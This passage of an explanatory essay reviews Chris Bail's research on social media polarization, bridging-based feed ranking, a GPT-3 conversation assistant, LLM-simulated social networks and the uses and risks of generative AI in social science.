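An experiment on Bluesky, a smaller rival of X, bears more directly on the prism. William Brady and colleagues compared a chronological feed with one that promoted the posts with the most engagement, before and after the 2024 election. The engagement feed increased the share of moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election, according to Northwestern University (2026). Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) reports that users of the engagement feed also came to think the country was more polarized. These results are good evidence for Bail's claim that social media distorts people's view of politics, but they are also evidence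 against putting most of the responsibility on users, because a change in ranking was enough to make the distortion worse.

Bail has also reviewed this literature with the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt in *Social Media and Political Dysfunction*, an open online document that sorts studies by the question they address and the answer they support. They invite other researchers to add to it. The two agree about motives, and in an endorsement reprinted in *Praise for Breaking the Social Media Prism*, Haidt tells readers to watch people's "quest for status and group identity" instead of their exposure to information. They disagree about how much damage the platforms have done. Haidt argued in a 2022 essay in *The Atlantic* that like, share and retweet buttons had helped to make American institutions dysfunctional. Bail is more doubtful that the evidence supports a claim that large, and puts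 more weight on instincts that predate the buttons.

### Proposals for reform

Bail's book proposes a platform that gives people status for appealing to both parties. It would rank posts higher when they please different audiences, and would replace the like count with a meter showing in red, blue and purple who had liked a post. Trolls could still post, but fewer people would see their posts. His lab has built smaller versions of these ideas, including a leaderboard of public figures whose tweets appeal to both sides and bots that repost those tweets.

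DiscussIt had none of these features, as Hill noticed, so its results aren't evidence for them. The experiments on X and Bluesky offer indirect support, since they show that ranking matters, but neither rewarded posts for approval across party lines. Chauchard thought most of the proposals unrealistic because they went against the platforms' commercial interests. The evidence for this conflict is mixed. Engagement fell slightly in the X experiment, while a third feed on Bluesky, which limited the most extreme users, reduced toxic content without making the platform less enjoyable.

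Duke Magazine reports that Bail "received word in October" that Twitter would adopt his proposal to boost posts with appeal across partisan divides. The magazine quotes no statement from Twitter and describes only a plan. In early 2022, Bail received $2,675 for advising the company's Incentives Team, which was looking for ways to encourage positive behavior. His ideas may well have reached the people making decisions, but this doesn't establish that Twitter ever changed its feed, or that his book was the reason. Elon Musk bought the company in October 2022 and soon dismissed much of its staff. X's Community Notes feature uses a similar principle, publishing a correction only when users who usually disagree rate it helpful. However, it selects corrections, not posts, and Twitter began testing it in January 2021, before the book came out.

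Platforms have more often offered users a filter, and the lab's research suggests that filters can disappoint them. In *Experiments offering social media users the choice to avoid toxic political content*, Alqabandi, Tierney and colleagues (2026) showed people identical posts from a fictional platform and gave half the option to filter out toxic politics. Those with the option were more satisfied with the platform, but people who chose to filter rated the posts as more hostile than did similar people who had no choice. In a second experiment, people who saw only positive posts rated them as more hostile than people who saw a mixture rated theirs. The researchers think that a filter raises expectations, or that users judge posts harshly to train it.

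People rating invented posts may not behave as they would on a platform they use every day. The comparison involving people who chose the filter is also less reliable than the one for satisfaction, because they selected themselves. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) describes two trials with 200,000 users of Nextdoor, a real social network for neighbors. Filtering changed how much offensive content people saw, but not how much they read or posted. The trials did not settle whether users found the remaining posts more hostile.

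In "Social-media reform is flying blind" (*Nature*, March 2022), Bail argued that reformers lack this kind of evidence. He hopes to supply it with a researcher-run network, like the one his lab has been developing, where scientists could switch individual features on and off. He also wants to test more radical changes, including replacing the news feed, which he suspects is polarizing in itself because it shows people a string of messages instead of a society. Van Loon, Katta and colleagues continue work on such a network in *Designing Social Media to Promote Productive Political Dialogue* (2025). For a July 2026 version listed by Duke University, the researchers recruited 1,043 Americans to try a platform designed to encourage open-minded discussion.

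## Generative AI as a help in conversation and as a research tool

DiscussIt did not help the strangers who chatted on it write their messages. In October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Bail and seven colleagues tested whether a language model could improve such conversations by suggesting more considerate wording.

### An AI assistant for arguments about guns

For *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse* (2023), Argyle, Bail and colleagues recruited 1,574 people and paired those who wanted stricter American gun laws with those who thought the laws were about right or too strict. In randomly chosen pairs, one person received writing suggestions from GPT-3, an early large language model.

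Suppose that person types, "Nobody needs a rifle like that to hunt deer." Before the partner sees the message, the system uses GPT-3 to write three alternatives. One restates the partner's point to show that the writer has understood it, one acknowledges that the partner's view is legitimate without agreeing with it, and one makes the writer's own point more politely. The writer can send any of these, edit one, or keep the original. The first suggestions appear with the writer's first message longer than four words, and more follow on every other turn until there have been four sets, however polite or rude the writer has been.

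People took a suggestion about two-thirds of the time. The messages they chose contained more positive emotion and more acknowledgement of the other person than the ones they had typed, but covered the same topics.

Afterwards, participants rated how well their partner had understood and respected them, and answered questions about democratic reciprocity, the willingness to give political opponents the same hearing and respect one wants for oneself. The assistant mainly helped the partners of the people who used it. When someone had received at least one prompt, their partner rated the conversation about 4 percentage points higher than people in unassisted chats did, and scored about 2.5 points higher on democratic reciprocity. In chats that reached all four prompts, partners scored about 6 points higher on reciprocity. The people who used the assistant did not rate their conversations as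 better, but their reciprocity rose by about as much as their partners' did.

The 6-point figure is less certain than the smaller ones, because only 44% of participants were in full-length chats. The researchers compared them with people in equally long unassisted chats, which is fair only if the prompts did not affect who stayed. The prompts could hardly have affected whether a pair reached the first one, but the earlier prompts could have affected whether it reached the fourth. The researchers ran several checks, which supported their assumption that the prompts had no such effect. Another limit is that the control group received no prompts of any kind. A plain reminder to reread a message before sending it might have produced some of the same benefit.

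Views on gun policy shifted slightly during the conversations, but no more with the assistant than without it. The researchers found this reassuring, since they wanted a tool that would not push people toward either side. When they contacted participants again nearly three months later, they found no evidence that the benefits had lasted.

A platform could avoid that problem by offering the assistant all the time. Bail's profile at Duke University says his research on AI and conflict mediation "inspired a new product on NextDoor", but it does not name the product or cite anything from the company. The claim is plausible, because a rephrasing tool would fit easily into an app where neighbors argue in writing, but Duke's statement is the only support for it. Even if true, the claim doesn't show that the product improves conversations on Nextdoor.

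### Simulated news feeds

Bail's proposal to rank posts by their appeal to both parties was harder to test than a chat assistant, because it requires a whole social network. Törnberg, Valeeva and colleagues, including Bail, tried it on artificial users in *Simulating Social Media Using Large Language Models* (2023). They built an agent-based model, in which many artificial individuals follow rules or prompts while researchers observe the group outcome. Agents in older models of this kind could not use language, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 write for the new agents.

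Each of the 500 agents had a persona based on a Twitter user who had answered the 2020 American National Election Study, a large survey of voters. The persona included details such as age, religion, party and vote, and the model generated a name, hobbies and personality traits. Agents who posted saw 15 news stories from July 1, 2020, drawn from outlets their human counterpart followed, and shared one with a comment. Other agents could then like the post or reply. Each simulation covered roughly one day.

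The researchers ran the network with three feeds. One showed each agent the most popular posts from accounts it followed, which mostly had politics similar to its own. Another showed the most popular posts from everyone. The third, a "bridging" feed, also drew on everyone's posts but ranked them by likes from members of the party opposing the author's. An automated tool scored the toxicity of the language from 0 to 1.

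| Feed | Toxicity | Comments crossing party lines | Likes crossing party lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed accounts | 0.09 | 5.5% | 1.5% |
| Everyone | 0.13 | 15% | 11% |
| Bridging | 0.07 | 66.5% | 41% |

(The percentages follow from an index that the researchers reported, which runs from −1, when all interaction stays within a party, to 1, when all of it crosses.)

Opening the feed to everyone increased both contact and toxicity, because agents replied to provocative posts from the other side, which pushed those posts higher. The bridging feed produced the most contact and the least toxicity. Törnberg and colleagues concluded tentatively that such a feed could bring opponents together without making them hostile.

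This result is partly due to the design, since a feed that selects posts for their cross-party likes will collect more of those likes. The low toxicity is more informative, but only if GPT-3.5 reacts to political opponents as people do. The researchers noted that developers train these models to be more polite than real users. They were somewhat reassured that the "everyone" feed was about as toxic as American Twitter at the time, but no human judges had yet assessed the conversations. GPT-3.5's training text also included a lot of commentary about echo chambers and online outrage, so the model may have reproduced popular beliefs about partisans instead of their behavior.

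The researchers presented the simulation as a way to find designs worth testing on people. *Independently testing prosocial interventions*, a set of recommendations from 31 researchers, gives fully simulated platforms the same preliminary role. A wrong result from a simulation used this way does little harm as long as the human experiment follows.

### Telling simulated users from real ones

Two years later, Bail and Törnberg helped to test the assumption behind such simulations. For *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) asked nine language models to reply to real posts on X, Bluesky and Reddit in the style of particular users. They then trained a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to tell the models' replies from human ones, a task in which guessing would be right half the time.

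When the models had only a description of the user, the classifier was right at least 85% of the time for every model on every platform. The researchers then calibrated the models to resemble real users more closely. They added ten of the user's earlier replies to the prompt, then relevant earlier posts, and then trained the models further on human replies. Finally, they had each model write 20 replies to every post and picked the one a second classifier rated most human. After calibration, the main classifier still identified AI text with 70–80% accuracy.

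The real replies and earlier posts consistently made the text harder to detect. Further training had mixed effects, and a description of the user made little difference or even made the text easier to detect. This raises doubts about the 2023 simulation, which relied on such descriptions. Toxicity, one of the simulation's main outcomes, was also among the features that best distinguished the models' text from human text. A simulated network can match Twitter's average toxicity even if its hostile posts appear in the wrong places.

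The researchers also found a trade-off between sounding human and matching the meaning of the user's real reply. On Bluesky, the typical score for similarity of meaning, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.51 when they picked the candidate closest in meaning to the real reply, but 0.32 when they picked the one that looked most human. Picking for meaning did not reliably make the text harder to detect. This method also requires the real reply, which a researcher simulating a new situation would not have.

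Pagan and colleagues went beyond their evidence when they concluded that even the most advanced systems remain distinguishable from people. Eight of the nine models they tested were small, with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The ninth had 70 billion and did no better, but one larger model from 2024 can't show that scale makes no difference. All nine were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and none was a leading commercial model.

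*Can Generative AI Improve Social Science Research?*, a 2023 draft by Bail, describes experiments in which readers could not reliably distinguish human writing from foreign policy statements by GPT-2 or job and dating profiles by GPT-3. These results are compatible with the classifier's success because people are easier to fool. A classifier learns from many labeled replies and can use small differences in word length or emotional tone, whereas a reader judges a few texts by whether they seem plausible. Fooling readers is enough for an experiment that needs a convincing chat partner, but a simulation meant to predict how a population will behave has to meet a higher standard.

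AI's ability to fool people also threatens research with real participants. Anders, Buder and colleagues (2026) warn in *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* that AI agents can now pass as human respondents in online studies. Bail's experiments have relied heavily on people recruited online, so this risk affects his human data as well as his simulations.

### "Can Generative AI improve social science?"

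Bail revised his draft and published it in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* as *Can Generative AI improve social science?* (2024). His answer is a qualified yes. He thinks generative AI could improve surveys, online experiments, text analysis and agent-based models.

In the draft, Bail explained that a researcher can give a model a respondent's demographic details and ask how that person would answer a survey. He thought such "silicon samples" could help test a questionnaire before anyone paid to send it out, but did not expect them to replace human respondents soon. For an experiment on hiring, a model could produce pictures of job applicants of different races without using photographs of real people. Researchers could also have groups of bots express a majority opinion and watch whether a human participant goes along with it. For text analysis, Bail cited a study in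 which GPT-3 put statements about British elections in the same categories as trained human coders 95% of the time.

He also thought that one of the most important benefits might be helping social scientists to program. SICSS was set up to address the same shortage of programming skills. This prediction has held up well. Pepinsky (2026), in *Agentic AI and Social Science Research Practice*, had mostly been looking for things AI could not do, but called Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, a "game-changer for social scientists". Bail's 2023 guess that expectations of generative AI were probably at their peak has held up less well.

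His first concern is bias. He cited research by Shibani Santurkar and colleagues, who gave language models American opinion surveys and found that most answered more liberally than the public and represented people over 65 especially poorly. Asking a model to answer as a member of a group partly corrects this, but only if researchers know which groups it misrepresents. Bail pointed out that isolated elderly people are unlikely to complain, so nobody may think to check whether models misrepresent them.

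Replication is difficult because companies disclose little about how they train their models, and the same prompt can produce different answers. In slides for a National Academies talk, Bail showed six different replies, apparently from a language model, to the question in his essay's title.

The ethical problem is partly about consent. Participants who know they are talking to an AI may react to that fact instead of to what it writes, but if they don't know, researchers may expose them to abuse or falsehoods without their consent. Bail suggested telling participants they might meet an AI, then mixing human and AI partners. The gun experiment avoided this problem by presenting GPT-3 openly as an assistant and letting people reject its suggestions.

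In the published essay, Bail also lists environmental harm and the spread of low-quality research. The risk of low-quality research has grown as AI agents have taken on more of the work. *AI All The Way Down* describes a possible fully automated process in which AI runs the analyses, writes the report and increasingly reviews it. Mistakes could then reach publication without a person having checked any stage closely.

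Bail's main remedy is for social scientists to build open-source infrastructure for research on human behavior, because researchers everywhere need access to good tools and because further progress in AI will require a better understanding of the social forces that guide people. An open model that researchers control would also help with replication, since they could keep a fixed version and inspect its training data. It would not remove bias by itself, because researchers would still have to decide how to train it. Developers' modifications can change how well a model simulates human attitudes, so Lyman, Hepner and colleagues compared versions of six open-source models in *Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research* (2025). Törnberg, Bail and their co-authors acknowledged in 2023 that building a good research model and protecting it from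 abuse would take substantial time and money.

The abstract of Bail's September 2026 lecture in Copenhagen, in SODAS's *The Past, Present, and Future of Computational Social Science* (2026), repeats the essay's argument almost word for word, including the call for open-source infrastructure. The main difference is that in 2024 he wrote that AI's influence on social science was "not yet known", but now says researchers are beginning to understand it.

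### Models in place of people

The strongest objection to replacing human participants with a model applies even if the model is open and stable. Researchers need human answers to check whether the simulated ones are right, but if they already have human answers, they have little need for the simulation. A model's record on old questions offers some reassurance about similar new ones, but researchers most want simulations for unfamiliar situations, such as a news feed that no platform has tried.

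*The Problems of LLM-generated Data in Social Science Research* (2024) discusses Bail's proposal for open-source models and examines what kind of legitimacy knowledge from generated data could have. The psychologist M. J. Crockett, who cites Bail's essay, calls for social scientists to question the "uncritical embrace" of AI (Crockett 2026). Argyle, Busby and Gubler, three of Bail's co-authors on the gun experiment, have also become cautious. In *The Science of Quantitative Social Science in an Age of Artificial Intelligence*, they see much promise in AI but warn that its risks may overwhelm its benefits unless social scientists understand the technology better and apply scientific methods to it more carefully.

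Most of Bail's recommendations withstand the objection, because he would use simulations to prepare for research with people. The objection is a bigger problem for his suggestion, in the draft, of simulating a study in advance to find out whether it might harm participants, as Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience were accused of doing. He called this low-risk as long as only simulated agents took part. But if the simulation wrongly suggested that a study was safe, researchers might then run it with people. Simulations can still be useful for revealing dangers, but finding none should not replace an ethical review.

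### The Society-Centered AI Initiative

Duke's Society-Centered AI Initiative, which Bail has directed since 2024, brings together social scientists, computer scientists, engineers and others to study how AI affects human behavior and how society shapes AI. Duke University's *Trinity College of Arts & Sciences Launches Society-Centered AI Initiative* describes some of the faculty's projects. Jon Green, a political scientist, wants to use chatbots for long interviews with far more people than human interviewers could reach. Pardis Emami-Naeini, a computer scientist, is designing a "nutrition" label that tells users what an AI product does with their data.

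The initiative began with plans for three years of events. In 2025, it co-sponsored a symposium with more than 700 attendees, where the AI researcher Yann LeCun gave the initiative's first distinguished lecture. More than 950 people from over 80 companies and 50 universities attended the next conference, on February 12–14, 2026, according to Duke University's *2026 Conference on Society-Centered AI* (2026). Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Nicholas Christakis, a sociologist at Yale, gave the keynotes, and a panel discussed AI companionship and intimacy.

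The assistant in the gun experiment helped people phrase what they already wanted to say. Bail's Templeton-funded project on AI agents and open-mindedness goes further, because an agent that tries to make people more open-minded would aim to change how they think, even if it took no side on policy. Researchers would therefore have to be more careful about consent and about what counts as success.

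### Public views on AI

Bail is more hopeful about AI than many critics of social media are. When Duke launched the initiative, he acknowledged the usual concerns about privacy, racial bias and inequality, but emphasized that AI could help researchers "study entire societies instead of just small groups of people". In the 2023 draft, he predicted that developers would need social scientists to teach AI systems how to behave in groups, where many rules are unwritten and serving a single user is not enough.

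The harms he discusses most are misinformation, discrimination and people's misuse of AI. He also worries that AI-generated errors will fill the internet and then enter the training data of later models. He described the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause in developing new models, but neither endorsed nor opposed it. In a footnote, he wrote, without citing a survey, that most AI experts reject the idea that AI will surpass human intelligence and threaten human existence. He does not give his own view of catastrophic risk in any of these writings and talks, or of alignment, the problem of making advanced AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

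Bail has written more about governing research than about regulating the industry. He wants companies to be more open about how they train their models, and he endorses Salganik's advice that researchers should hold themselves to higher standards than university ethics boards require. He saw promise in watermarks, hidden patterns that identify AI-generated text, but doubted that they would work widely because companies would have to agree to use them and anyone could avoid them by running a leaked or open-source model. He described open-source efforts as largely unregulated. This is a difficulty for his own proposal, since the openness that lets researchers inspect and repeat one another's work also makes a model easier to misuse.
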